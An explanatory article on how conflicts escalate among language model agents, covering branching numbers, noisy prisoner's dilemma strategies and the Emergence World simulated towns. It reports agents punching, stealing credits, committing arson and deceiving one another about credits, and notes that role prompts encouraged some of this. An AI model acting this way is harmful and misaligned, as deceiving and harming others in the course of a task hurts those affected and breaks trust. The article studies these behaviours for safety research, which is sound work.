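# How small conflicts escalate among language model agents

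## What is an escalation cascade among language model agents?

An escalation cascade is a chain of events in which one hostile act causes others, which grow in number, grow in severity or involve more agents. A language model agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly observes its surroundings, decides what to do and acts through tools, usually with a stored memory of earlier events. Researchers study these cascades in repeated games and in simulated towns, where agents move, talk, trade, vote and can harm one another over simulated days or weeks. Most of the work dates from 2025 and 2026.

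*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a 73-minute example from the first day of one such town. At 18:25 an agent named Blackbox punched another, Anchor, who punched back in the same minute. A little over an hour later a third agent, Flora, threatened Anchor and then stole Anchor's credits, the currency agents there need to recharge their energy. Anchor responded by threatening Flora with a bounty.

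A hostile act is an act by one agent that harms another's resources, safety or standing. The punches, the theft and the threats all qualify. Retaliation is a hostile act against an agent in response to that agent's earlier hostile act. Retaliation can go on for a long time without escalating. For example, two agents who trade one punch a day for two weeks have a feud, but it isn't growing. The feud escalates if the punches become more frequent, if the agents move on to something worse, such as burning down a house, or if other agents join in. Each of these can happen without the others, so a study that tracks only one may miss the rest.

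The branching number, *b*, is the average number of further hostile acts that each hostile act directly causes. One initial act leads on average to *b* more, those lead to *b*², and so on. If *b* is below one, the expected total, including the first act, is 1/(1 − *b*), which gives two acts when *b* is 0.5 and ten when it is 0.9. If *b* is above one, the chain can keep growing, though it may still die out early by chance. Under strict one-for-one retaliation, *b* is exactly one. If every fourth act also provokes a single act from a bystander, *b* rises to 1.25. Forgiveness, which means returning to cooperation after a harm without first retaliating in full, lowers *b*. A mediator, which is a third party that helps disputants agree or plays a move on behalf of those who delegate to it, might also lower it.

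### How the agents work

Several of the later simulations adapt a design from *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023), which populated a small virtual town called Smallville with 25 agents running on a version of ChatGPT. Each agent began with a one-paragraph biography. A language model works only from its prompt, the text it receives before it answers, and the full record of an agent's life was too long to fit. Park and colleagues therefore built four components around the model.

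The memory stream is a running list of short, timestamped records in plain English. It covers everything the agent perceives, including its own actions and those of others nearby. Before the agent acts, the program retrieves records that are recent, important and relevant to the present situation, and copies them into the prompt. When a record enters the stream, the model rates its importance from 1 to 10. For example, cleaning a room got a 2 and asking out a crush got an 8.

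Reflection turned records into general conclusions. Two or three times a simulated day, once enough important things had happened, the program gave the model the agent's 100 latest records and prompted it for questions those records could answer. The program then retrieved memories relevant to those questions and prompted the model for insights, such as that a student named Klaus was dedicated to his research. It stored these insights in the memory stream, where later retrieval could find them alongside ordinary observations. For planning, the model sketched the day in five to eight parts and broke these down into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. At every time step, the model also decided whether to continue the plan or react to what the agent had just seen.

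Park and colleagues wanted to simulate believable daily life, and their best-known result is a Valentine's Day party. They gave one agent the intention of holding it, the agents passed the invitation to one another, and five turned up at the right time. A quarrel could spread the same way. A punch would enter the victim's memory stream, probably with a high importance score, and would be retrieved into the victim's prompt the next time the attacker appeared. The victim might form a reflection that the attacker is dangerous. It could also tell other agents about the punch, much as the residents of Smallville spread the news that one of them was running for mayor.

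The agents in Emergence World have a similar design, with three separate memories: a timestamped record of events, a diary, and a relationship file that labels other agents by trust and past conflict. They act through more than 120 tools, which are commands that the surrounding software carries out. "Punch", "steal" and "vote" are all tools, so the log can show the minute when a punch happened. Park and colleagues caution that describing agents as doing things is shorthand and doesn't imply human-like agency. The same applies to words such as "retaliate" and "fear".

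### Games that stand in for conflict

Towns are hard to control, so many experiments use a social dilemma, a game in which each player gains by not cooperating, though all do better if all cooperate. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or to defect, and defection simply means the uncooperative choice. With the usual payoffs the game looks like this, with the first player's points given first:

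| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who defects scores 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Defecting scores higher either way, but if both players defect, each scores 1 instead of the 3 they would have scored by both cooperating.

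Repeating the game changes the calculation because each player can respond to the other's last move. Suppose the game continues after every round with probability *p*, and a single defection ends cooperation for good. Steady cooperation is then worth 3/(1 − *p*) points on average. A player who defects gets 5 points immediately and 1 in each later round, for an average total of 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Cooperation is at least as good whenever *p* is one half or more. The prospect of retaliation can therefore sustain cooperation, but once the players retaliate, each earns 1 point instead of 3 in every later round.

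In a shared-resource game, several agents draw on one stock that regrows, and they can continue only while their combined take stays within the regrowth. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) designed a fishery where five agents share a lake of up to 100 tons of fish. Whatever they leave doubles each month up to that limit, but the stock is lost for good if it falls below five tons.

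A defection or an oversized catch leaves the other players worse off, and in that sense it is a hostile act. But the move alone does not show whether the agent acted out of revenge, greed or caution, or made an arithmetic error.

### Shared causes, neglect and technical errors

In a cascade, earlier acts cause later ones. Ten agents who each steal because they are short of credits can produce as many thefts as a feud. In principle, researchers can tell the two apart by rerunning the town simulation without the first act and checking whether the later ones disappear.

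Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, describe a case where many of them probably would not. They split a town of 25 agents into two groups and, in some conditions, repeatedly gave every agent statements such as "You strongly feel physically threatened by Group B". Hostile acts peaked early and then declined. In a regression on hourly rates, the coefficient for the planted belief in a physical or material threat was 0.33, while the coefficient for the rate of hostile acts in the previous hour was only 0.04. That looks more like many agents responding to one common cause than like a chain. However, the regression does not track which agent responded to which, and retaliation as quick as Anchor's would fall within the same hour and not affect the second coefficient.

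The Emergence World example may not be the single escalating sequence that Akkil and colleagues present. Anchor's two replies are plainly retaliation, but the message that accompanied Flora's threat complained of "tax evaders" and did not mention the punch. Flora might have robbed Anchor that evening even without the punch.

A group can also collapse without hostility. It collapses when it can no longer sustain itself, because its members die or its shared resource is gone. Akkil and colleagues ran the same town with different models behind the agents, and in the version that used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, all ten agents died although they committed hardly any crimes. Agents in that world die only when their energy runs out or when the town votes to remove them. The agents in this town never cast a vote, so they died because they had let their energy run out.

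The fishery has a similar pattern. Several of the models that Piatti and colleagues tested in 2024 never kept a resource alive past the first month. The agents in that game choose their first catch privately and simultaneously, and only learn afterwards what the others took, so a collapse in the first month cannot be retaliation. Piatti and colleagues attributed most of the failures to the models not working out how their catches would later affect the group.

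Technical errors that spread along a chain of agents differ from escalating conflicts, though the terms are easy to confuse. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use "error cascade" for a process in which one agent states something false, later agents reuse it as a premise, and the group settles into a false consensus. Their condition for early growth resembles the branching number. If an agent picks up a neighbour's error with probability β in each round and drops it at rate δ, the error initially spreads when βρ is greater than δ. Here ρ is the largest eigenvalue of the table recording which agent reads which, and it tends to be larger where agents read more of one another's output. Errors can also shrink. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) passed answers along chains of three agents. A score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422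 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last, but factual accuracy also dropped slightly.

An error spreads because the next agent accepts it, so a good fact-check can stop it. A conflict can spread even when no one is mistaken. An accurate report that Blackbox punched Anchor could bring Anchor's friends into the quarrel just as well as a false one.

### How researchers measure escalation

The most direct measure in the towns is a count of harmful tool calls. Akkil and colleagues count successful punches, thefts and acts of arson, which covers three of the five acts in the exchange between Blackbox, Anchor and Flora. The count leaves out the two threats, and it would also have left out a failed theft. It gives a punch the same weight as a fire that closes a building for four hours. It also leaves out lies. The version of the town that ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 had no punches, thefts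 or fires in fifteen days, but it had 18 verified cases of agents misleading others about credits, more than in any other version. These agents typically pleaded for credits while holding unspent ones. Akkil and colleagues therefore treat deception as a separate indicator.

Studies of repeated games usually report the cooperation rate, the share of choices that are cooperative. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tracked it over games of up to 500 rounds while varying the history length, the number of past rounds an agent can see when it decides. The rate doesn't show the order of choices, so 50 per cent could mean 250 peaceful rounds followed by 250 hostile ones, two players taking turns to punish each other, or one player exploiting the other throughout. Averaging over several runs hides more detail. Liu and colleagues found that one model's results with long histories could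 vary between runs with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points, so the mean may not describe any game the agents played.

Survivor counts, or the number of months a shared resource lasts, show how badly things ended but not why. In the version of Emergence World that ran on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, all ten agents survived the fifteen days even though crimes mounted throughout. The town without any crimes had the same number of survivors, and the GPT-5-mini town had far fewer, even though it had hardly any conflict.

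Time to first attack measures how long peace holds. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had pairs of agents choose in each period between attacking and doing nothing, and recorded when the first attack came and whether it was one-sided or simultaneous. In the basic version, nearly all wars began in the first period. The game ends at the first attack, so it cannot show whether the victim would have retaliated.

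None of these figures is a branching number. To estimate one, a researcher would have to link each hostile act to the earlier act that provoked it. They could do this using the agents' recorded reasons, which may be incomplete, or by rerunning the simulation many times without the earlier act.

### The mechanisms

Five mechanisms recur in explanations of why one hostile act leads to another. The first is retaliation, in which the victim of one hostile act commits the next. Fear can start a conflict before anyone has done harm, because an agent that expects an attack may strike first. Agents in Chupilkin's game often gave this reason in their private notes. Memory keeps a record of an old injury in the prompt, where it can affect decisions long afterward. Reputation is what agents believe about another agent based on past conduct they saw or heard about, and it spreads a quarrel to agents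 who were not part of it. Through imitation, an agent with no grievance may start to steal or burn because the agents around it do.

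## Why can one hostile act start a long chain of retaliation?

Game theorists studied retaliation with the repeated prisoner's dilemma for decades before language models existed. *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) describes a tournament in which computer programs, most of them written by game theorists, played the game against one another. The winner was tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It also won a second tournament, whose entrants had all seen the results of the first.

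Tit-for-tat never defects first, and it returns to cooperation as soon as the other player does. Harsher retaliation did worse. One program cooperated until the other player first defected, then defected in every later round. It came seventh of 14 in the first tournament and 52nd of 62 in the second. Axelrod (2000) explains in *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory* that some opponents tried an occasional defection to see what would happen. When the program kept punishing them, they gave up and defected for most of the remaining rounds, so both sides scored badly.

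Every program in those tournaments made exactly the move it had chosen. Tit-for-tat does much worse when players can make mistakes.

### How one mistake echoes

The table shows two tit-for-tat players with the payoffs from the previous section. The first five rounds follow an example from *Don't Look Back in Anger* (Herrera and Kydd, 2023), and round 6 adds a second mistake.

| Round | First player | Second player | Points | What happens |
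|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3, 3 | Both start by cooperating |
| 2 | Cooperates | Defects | 0, 5 | The second player defects by mistake |
| 3 | Defects | Cooperates | 5, 0 | The first player retaliates |
| 4 | Cooperates | Defects | 0, 5 | The second player retaliates |
| 5 | Defects | Cooperates | 5, 0 | The first player retaliates |
| 6 | Defects | Defects | 1, 1 | The second player retaliates, and the first defects by mistake |
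| 7 | Defects | Defects | 1, 1 | Both retaliate |

Each player retaliates only once for each defection, but the other player treats that retaliation as a new defection and retaliates in turn. After one mistaken defection, the players would take turns defecting forever and average 2.5 points each if neither made another mistake. If a second mistake makes one of them defect when it would have cooperated, both then defect in every round until one cooperates by mistake. If mistakes only ever turn cooperation into defection, as Herrera and Kydd assume, the mutual defection never ends.

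When mistakes happen in both directions, the players instead cooperate half the time in the long run. Suppose each player has the same chance, ε, of making the opposite of the intended move in every round. The first player's move in round 1 becomes the second player's move in round 2, then the first player's again in round 3, and so on. If this move is cooperative with probability *q* in one round, the probability in the next is *q*(1 − ε) + (1 − *q*)ε. The gap between *q* and one half is therefore multiplied by 1 − 2ε each round. A lower error rate only slows the approach to one half. Cooperation falls to about 75 per cent after 35 rounds if ε is 0.01, and after three rounds if ε is 0.1.

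The second player's opening move starts another sequence of copied moves, with its own independent mistakes. All four combinations of moves therefore become equally common, and each player averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points instead of 3. Two players who chose their moves by tossing coins would score the same. Grim (1996), in *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner’s Dilemma*, credits this result to Molander (1985).

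### Generosity and contrition

Generous tit-for-tat cooperates after every cooperation and also after a fraction *g* of defections. More forgiveness ends chains sooner, but it also makes the player easier to exploit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* entry gives Molander's formula for the rate that balances the two:

*g* = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}

T is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R the payoff for mutual cooperation, P the payoff for mutual defection and S the payoff for cooperating with a defector. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the first term is 1/3 and the second is 1/2, so *g* is 1/3. (The entry's own figure of 25 per cent for these payoffs appears to be a slip.)

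The first term covers a player who defects once and then cooperates again. That player gains 2 points from the defection and loses 3 in the next round if the generous player retaliates. The defection brings no net gain as long as the expected loss, 3(1 − *g*), is at least 2, so *g* can be at most 1/3. The second term covers a player who always defects. This player averages 5*g* + (1 − *g*) points per round, which is no more than the 3 points from steady cooperation as long as *g* is at most 1/2.

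Generosity helps a lot when mistakes are common. If each move has a 10 per cent chance of being switched to its opposite, two players who forgive a third of defections average about 2.74 points per round, compared with 2.25 for two tit-for-tat players. Two players who always try to cooperate would average 2.89, but anyone could exploit them.

Grim describes a 1992 simulation in which Nowak and Sigmund tested generosity in a population of 100 strategies. Each strategy had one probability of cooperating after the other player cooperated and another after the other player defected. Neither probability could be exactly 0 or 1, so every strategy made occasional mistakes. Strategies that scored well became more common in the next generation. In most runs, strategies that nearly always defected took over. When the starting population included a strategy very close to tit-for-tat, the defectors still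 spread at first, but then they ran out of players to exploit and tit-for-tat displaced them. A strategy that forgave about a third of defections then displaced tit-for-tat.

Grim reproduced the result but found that the generous strategy's share fell to less than a trillionth of its starting value before it recovered, so the strategy would have died out in a population of any realistic size. Grim also put the players on a grid, where they played only their neighbours and copied the most successful ones. The best strategy there was even more generous and forgave about two thirds of defections.

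Forgiveness lowers a player's score against an opponent who always defects. Without mistakes, the defector averages 1 point a round against tit-for-tat and 2.33 against generous tit-for-tat, while the generous player averages 0.67, compared with 1 for tit-for-tat. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma (2013)*, which studied a version where the players move in turn, also found that forgiveness fails in a population dominated by exploiters. More noise does not always call for more forgiveness either. When nearly half of all moves are mistakes, the other player's behaviour is close to random, and the best response is to defect every time.

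Under contrite tit-for-tat, a player who defects by mistake doesn't retaliate when punished for it. In the example above, the first player would still retaliate in round 3, but the second player would cooperate in round 4, and the dispute would end after two defections. The strategy still punishes every deliberate defection. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) found that generosity works very well against players who have not adapted to mistakes, and that contrition restores cooperation even faster once the other players have adapted.

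However, contrition requires the players to agree on who started it. If the second player believes that it cooperated in round 2, the retaliation in round 3 looks unprovoked. Herrera and Kydd show that two contrite players who blame each other can get stuck in mutual defection, because each waits for the other to accept punishment. One strategy that did well in their simulations cooperates after any round in which both players defected, no matter who was at fault. Language model agents could easily disagree about who started a conflict, since each usually keeps its own memory of what happened.

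### When a chain grows

The branching number *b* is one for strict tit-for-tat, so a single mistake starts a chain of retaliation that neither grows nor ends. If each player forgives a third of defections, *b* is 2/3, and one mistaken defection leads on average to 1/(1 − 2/3) = 3 defections, including the first.

Bystanders can turn a dispute like this into a growing one even if none of them is especially aggressive. Suppose it takes place in a town of ten agents, and each of the eight others responds to a hostile act with one of its own with probability 0.05, ignoring 19 acts out of 20 on average. The bystanders then add 8 × 0.05 = 0.4 to the branching number, raising it from 0.67 to about 1.07.

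When *b* is close to one, a small change in it greatly changes the expected number of hostile acts. With six bystanders, *b* would be 0.97 and an initial act would lead to 30 acts on average. With seven, *b* would be slightly above one and the expected total would have no limit. Even with eight, about four in five chains that start from a single act would die out by themselves, if every response is independent of the others. A researcher who ran the same town five times from the same first punch might see it turn violent only once.

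The 0.05 is an invented figure, and the forgiveness rate comes from a two-player game. The calculation also treats all acts alike, from insults to arson. It assumes that an agent's tenth response is as likely as its first, though memory and gossip could make later responses more likely. In a real town, the chain can't grow forever, because agents die, run out of energy or have a limited number of turns each day.

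Researchers in other fields estimate branching numbers with a Hawkes process, a model in which events occur at a background rate and each event temporarily raises the rate of later ones. The model's branching ratio is the same quantity as *b*. *Intermittency in firm bankruptcies from register data (2026)* estimates this ratio from the number of bankruptcies in successive periods. Events that trigger one another come in bursts, so the counts vary more than they would if the events were independent. But a recession also produces bursts of bankruptcies, even if no bankruptcy causes another. Hostile acts would pose the same problem wherever agents share a motive, as they did in the town that Abdurahman and colleagues studied, because the acts could come in bursts without provoking one another.

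A search found no estimates of *b* from hostile acts by language model agents. The closest work is *HawkesLLM (2026)*, which fits a Hawkes process to a text simulation and estimates how much activity at one point in a network raises later activity at another. Researchers could apply the same method to the timestamped punches and thefts in a town's log to get a separate estimate for each pair of agents, which would also show who tends to provoke whom.

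### Strategies that language models wrote

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, tested how mistakes affect strategies written by language models. They prompted two older models, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma in plain English. ChatGPT-4o then turned all the strategies into Python code, so the models did not choose individual moves during the games.

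Willis and colleagues used three styles of prompt. The plain one explained the game, the second also had the model criticise and rewrite its strategy, and the third presented the game as a story, such as a negotiation over trade protocols. For each model and style, they collected 25 strategies per attitude and played them against one another in matches of 1,000 rounds. In the noisy version, each move had a 10 per cent chance of flipping. The table gives the average points per round, first without noise and then with it.

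| Model and prompt | Cooperative against cooperative | Aggressive against aggressive | Aggressive against cooperative | Cooperative against aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, plain | 3.00 → 2.62 | 1.81 → 1.52 | 2.09 → 2.17 | 1.55 → 1.69 |
| ChatGPT-4o, self-criticism | 2.99 → 2.61 | 2.20 → 2.18 | 2.57 → 2.47 | 2.53 → 2.37 |
| ChatGPT-4o, story | 2.82 → 2.74 | 1.65 → 1.93 | 2.29 → 2.53 | 2.08 → 2.09 |
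| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, plain | 2.99 → 2.07 | 1.56 → 1.51 | 1.42 → 1.45 | 1.41 → 1.53 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, self-criticism | 2.86 → 2.05 | 1.87 → 1.95 | 2.18 → 2.02 | 2.10 → 1.98 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, story | 2.64 → 2.51 | 1.64 → 2.19 | 2.24 → 2.42 | 2.02 → 2.19 |

The cooperative and neutral strategies behaved similarly. Most cooperated first and then played something close to tit-for-tat, while the aggressive strategies typically defected first. Aggression always scored less than cooperation against a cooperative opponent, but with the plain prompt and no noise, it was the best response to an aggressive one. For ChatGPT-4o, an aggressive strategy scored 1.81 against another aggressive strategy, while a cooperative one scored 1.55.

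Noise hurt Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperative strategies most. With the plain prompt, their score against each other fell from 2.99 to 2.07, below the 2.25 that strict tit-for-tat would get. Willis and colleagues infer that about half of all rounds ended in mutual defection. They also noticed that Claude's strategies often compared their own running total with the opponent's. A strategy that keeps defecting until it has caught up would retaliate more than once for a single mistake, which may explain the low score. With the story prompt, Claude's strategies scored 2.51. ChatGPT-4o's cooperative strategies scored higher than Claude's under noise with every prompt, and with the story prompt they matched the 2.74 of generous tit-for-tat. Newer models may be more or less forgiving.

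Willis and colleagues also simulated what happens when successful strategies spread. They started with 12 players, let each play all the others, then replaced a random player with a copy of another, chosen with a probability proportional to its score. They repeated this until all 12 had the same attitude, and ran each set-up 100 times. With the plain prompt and four players of each attitude at the start, aggressive players took over in 14 per cent of runs for ChatGPT-4o and 4 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With noise, these figures were 16 and 15 per cent. When eight of the 12 players started as aggressive, noise raised the share of runs they took over from 35 to 60 per cent for ChatGPT-4o with the story prompt, but with the plain prompt it fell from 66 to 59 per cent.

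This seems odd, because under noise the aggressive strategies never outscored the cooperative ones against the same kind of opponent. Willis and colleagues suggest that players have less reason to retaliate when a defection might be an accident, which lets a mildly aggressive player get away with more. Chance may also explain part of the result. Noise narrowed the gaps between the scores, and if all the scores were equal, aggression would take over in one third of runs from the balanced start and two thirds from the aggressive one. Most of the results with noise are closer to those figures than the results without noise are.

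In a two-player game, retaliation falls on the player who provoked it. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), newer models wrote strategies for games with up to 256 players, who could see only how many of the others had cooperated. When simulated users copied whichever model and attitude earned more, larger groups ended up mostly selfish, with low total scores. In one of these games, each contribution to a common pot doubles and all the players share it equally. A player who retaliates by withholding a contribution lowers each other player's score by half a point in a group of four, but by only 0.03 points in a group of 64. In the larger group, the original defector loses very little, and the players who had cooperated lose the same amount.

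## What happened in the simulated towns that turned violent?

The town where Blackbox punched Anchor was one of five that Akkil and colleagues ran at Emergence AI, an American company that builds AI agents for businesses. Each town had the same map and the same ten characters, with the same roles, rules and starting credits, and each run was to last 15 days. Only the model behind the agents differed. Four towns each used a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini or xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast), and the fifth mixed all four.

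Agents have to work to stay alive because their energy drains constantly. They can recharge only at home, and doing so requires credits. Each agent starts with three. Every few days, the agents present their achievements at a landmark called Victory Arch, where their peers vote on who deserves a grant of more credits. Agents can also beg for credits or steal them. A thief takes all of the victim's credits, up to ten.

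The agents make their own laws by voting at the town hall. A proposal passes when 70 per cent of all agents support it, and a separate program then carries it out. A vote can change the constitution, transfer credits or permanently remove an agent. Agents die only if they are voted out or run out of energy, so a punch cannot kill one directly.

### How the five towns ended

The crime totals below come from the company's announcement of the study by Akkil and colleagues. Gizmodo's *Researchers Put AI Models in Charge of a Simulated Society* gives the number of proposals and level of dissent in the Gemini, Grok and mixed towns.

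| Town | Survivors | Crimes | Proposals | Votes in favour | Articles added to the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 58 | 98% | 32 |
| Gemini | 10 | 683 | 26 | 73% | 12 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 59 | 63% | 15 |
| Grok | 0, after about 4 days | 183 | 10 | 80% | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, within 7 days | 2 | 2 | No votes cast | 0 |

Gizmodo treats the percentages as shares of proposals that passed, but Akkil and colleagues define them as shares of individual votes. They also place the mixed town near 55 per cent, the level below which they describe gridlock, but this fits poorly with the 63 per cent figure.

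On the first day, the Claude agents passed twelve measures, including a tax on inactive agents and a system of trust scores. Akkil and colleagues suspect the agents were rubber-stamping proposals, because hardly anyone voted against one. However, each proposal passed automatically once it had six votes besides the proposer's. The agents cast 332 votes, just under six per proposal, so voting seems to have stopped at about that point, and some agents who disagreed may never have voted.

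The Gemini town had more crimes than the other four combined, and the total was still rising when the run ended. Verdict, a business technology site, reports that 507 of the crimes were physical conflicts and 111 were arsons. The other 65 were presumably thefts. The town's agents were also the most closely connected of any town, declaring 43 of 90 possible relationships. Akkil and colleagues describe the town as a "shared hallucination" because its agents together kept up elaborate stories that did not match the state of their world.

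### The first fight in the Grok town

Blackbox and Anchor seem to have been quarreling before the first recorded punch. Blackbox sent the message "Pay for that" as it hit Anchor, and Anchor punched back with a message that began "Back for more?" Both sound like responses to something earlier, which the published extract from the log does not include. The first recorded punch may not show who started the dispute.

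The agents' messages also echo their job descriptions. Anchor was the town's "conflict mediator", and its instructions called complacency "the enemy". It told Blackbox that it would "punch the complacency out". Flora, the resource strategist, had instructions to track stagnating agents and push for taxes, bounties and penalties. When it threatened Anchor, it complained of "stagnant pitches" as well as unpaid taxes. After the theft, Anchor demanded double the amount back.

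Five of the ten agents had committed violations by the end of the first day. Akkil and colleagues report that chains of punches, threats and thefts continued for the rest of the run. *AI社会实验* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, reports more than a hundred physical attacks and six fires in the town, one of which burned the police station.

According to Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, the researchers attribute the crimes to the simulations running long enough for the agents to develop distinct traits. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Grok agents were fighting within hours.

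Akkil and colleagues had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classify all 70,489 logged actions, and the daily counts give a rough idea of whether the violence grew. In the Grok town, it flagged 51 actions as violations on 29 March, the first day, then 93, 100, 71 and 84 on the next four. The first day was short, because the town had been running for only a few hours when an agent threw the first punch at 18:25. The town seems to have become violent almost immediately and then stayed about as violent. If some agents were already dead by the fourth or fifth day, the survivors may still have been getting more violent.

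The violence in the other two violent towns looks more like escalation. The classifier flagged 37 actions a day in the Gemini town over the first eight dates in the log and 80 a day over the last nine. In the mixed town, it flagged about 20 a day over the first eight dates and 162 on 8 April. But these figures include failed attempts and diary entries that only mention a crime, so some of the growth could come from agents writing about past violence as it accumulated.

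### Flora, Mira and Kade in the mixed town

Two agents committed most of the violence in the mixed town. The table uses per-agent counts from Akkil and colleagues. The last column should contain only punches, but Kade's entry was a threat.

| Agent | Role | Model | Thefts | Fires | Other violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flora | Resource strategist | Gemini | 9 | 28 | 77 |
| Mira | Behaviour analyst | Gemini | 11 | 25 | 66 |
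| Blackbox | Intelligence specialist | Grok | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Horizon | World explorer | GPT-5-mini | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Kade | Risk researcher | Claude | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Anchor | Conflict mediator | Gemini | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Spark | Innovation leader | GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Anvil | Capability architect | Grok | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Genome | Agent scientist | Grok | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lovely | Community anchor | Claude | 0 | 0 | 0 |

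Flora and Mira accounted for 216 of the 237 violations, or 91 per cent. 虎嗅网 reports that they formed an alliance, took power and burned down public institutions before they fell out. Mira later cast the deciding vote for its own removal. In its diary, it called this "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence", according to the announcement by Akkil and colleagues.

Flora set fire to three buildings on Day 4 and to twelve on Day 12. Its targets included Kade's home and the town library, both of which it burned twice. Agents cannot recharge in a burning home, so these attacks could have threatened Kade's survival.

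On Day 10, Kade confronted Flora with the message "You burned my home twice. You burned the Library twice", and then stole Flora's credits twice. The threat and the thefts were Kade's only violations in 4,122 actions. In the Claude town, the same character running on the same model committed no violations in 1,826 actions.

Akkil and colleagues see this as normative drift, by which they mean that an agent's conduct depends partly on the norms of the agents around it. In their announcement, they go further and suggest that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers. They also refer there to Claude-based agents in the plural, although Kade committed all three violations and Lovely, the other Claude agent, committed none in about 4,000 actions.

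Kade's behaviour looks more like retaliation than like a newly learned norm. It threatened and robbed Flora, who had repeatedly attacked it, but didn't start burning buildings or robbing bystanders. Its response was also restrained, with only three hostile acts after Flora's long series of fires, far fewer than one-for-one retaliation would have produced. Nobody burned Kade's home in the Claude town, so we can't tell from that run whether it would have retaliated there too.

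### Three crime totals for one town

The mixed town has at least three crime totals: 237, 352 and 600. The largest is the classifier's raw output, which includes failed attempts, threats, lies and written mentions of crimes, so it can count a single theft several times. Akkil and colleagues publish it for completeness but do not use it as their measure of crime.

The announcement gives a total of 352 crimes. The per-agent table covers the same three tools as the paper's crime count but adds up to only 237. The difference could come from threats, since Akkil and colleagues list intimidation as a crime on the project's GitHub page. But the 237 already includes Kade's threat, so threats could explain at most part of the difference.

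The number of fires is also uncertain. The table lists 28 fires for Flora, but Akkil and colleagues give 56 elsewhere in the paper. On Day 10, Kade accused Flora of burning 27 buildings. If that was accurate, the twelve fires on Day 12 would bring Flora's total to at least 39, which makes 28 look too low. Using 56 would raise the town's total to 265, still well below 352.

In the other towns, the classifier counted 1,018 violations for Gemini, 414 for Grok, 29 for Claude and 23 for GPT-5-mini. All 29 in the Claude town were flagged as deception. The Gemini town had the most violations on both the classifier's count and the announced one, followed by the mixed town and then the Grok town, so the ranking is more reliable than any of the individual numbers.

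### The same models in different company

Akkil and colleagues also compare how often each model's agents broke the rules in the two settings, measuring violations as a share of all actions.

| Model | Single-model town | Mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude | 0% | 0.04% |

The largest change is Grok's drop from 4.6 to 0.4 per cent. Akkil and colleagues think the calmer agents around the Grok agents may have restrained them. The simplest explanation could be that fewer of their neighbours hit back. In the Grok town, Blackbox punched an agent that hit back within a minute. In the mixed town, Anchor ran on Gemini and committed only three violations in the whole run.

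The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the character's role. The 4.6 per cent figure is an average over all ten characters, including Flora and Anchor, who took part in the first fight, but in the mixed town Grok ran only Genome, Anvil and Blackbox. A fairer test would compare these three characters across the two towns.

In the same role, Kade had a violation rate of 3.6 per cent on Grok in the Grok town and 0.07 per cent on Claude in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues conclude that the rates depend on the model and not the role. But the three Gemini agents in the mixed town had rates of 7.8, 3.1 and 0.6 per cent, so agents on the same model in the same town could behave very differently. Role, chance or their history with other agents may explain the differences.

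### How the set-up invited violence

Every agent has a need called Influence, alongside energy, knowledge and self-care. Akkil and colleagues' prompt lists several ways to restore it, such as writing a good blog post or getting a proposal accepted. Another is to "assert social dominance through physical interactions", with punching and intimidation as the first two examples. Akkil and colleagues warn in the next sentence that physical violence is criminal, so the prompt gives agents reasons both for and against punching someone.

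Agents don't have to be violent. Hugs, kisses and flirting are on the same list as violent acts, and running out of Influence does not kill an agent. But a punch takes one action, while a blog post needs approval from another program that checks its quality, its length and whether it has an image. Agents also read in the prompt that they should have a "bias toward action", that passive agents lose energy and influence faster, and that they should use physical gestures because these are more memorable than words.

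The first two fighters had especially confrontational roles, so the punch between them is not very surprising. Anchor, the "conflict mediator", was told to "manufacture productive conflict", and the suggested methods included physical confrontations. It had no instruction to settle disputes. Blackbox, the intelligence specialist, was told to gather secrets, use them as leverage and "take what you can".

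The arson tool's description calls arson an extreme criminal act, to be used "only if your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". This wording comes close to suggesting motives. The word "character" could also lead a model to treat the town as fiction, where a burning building may make a better story. Akkil and colleagues say they included the criminal tools to create moral dilemmas.

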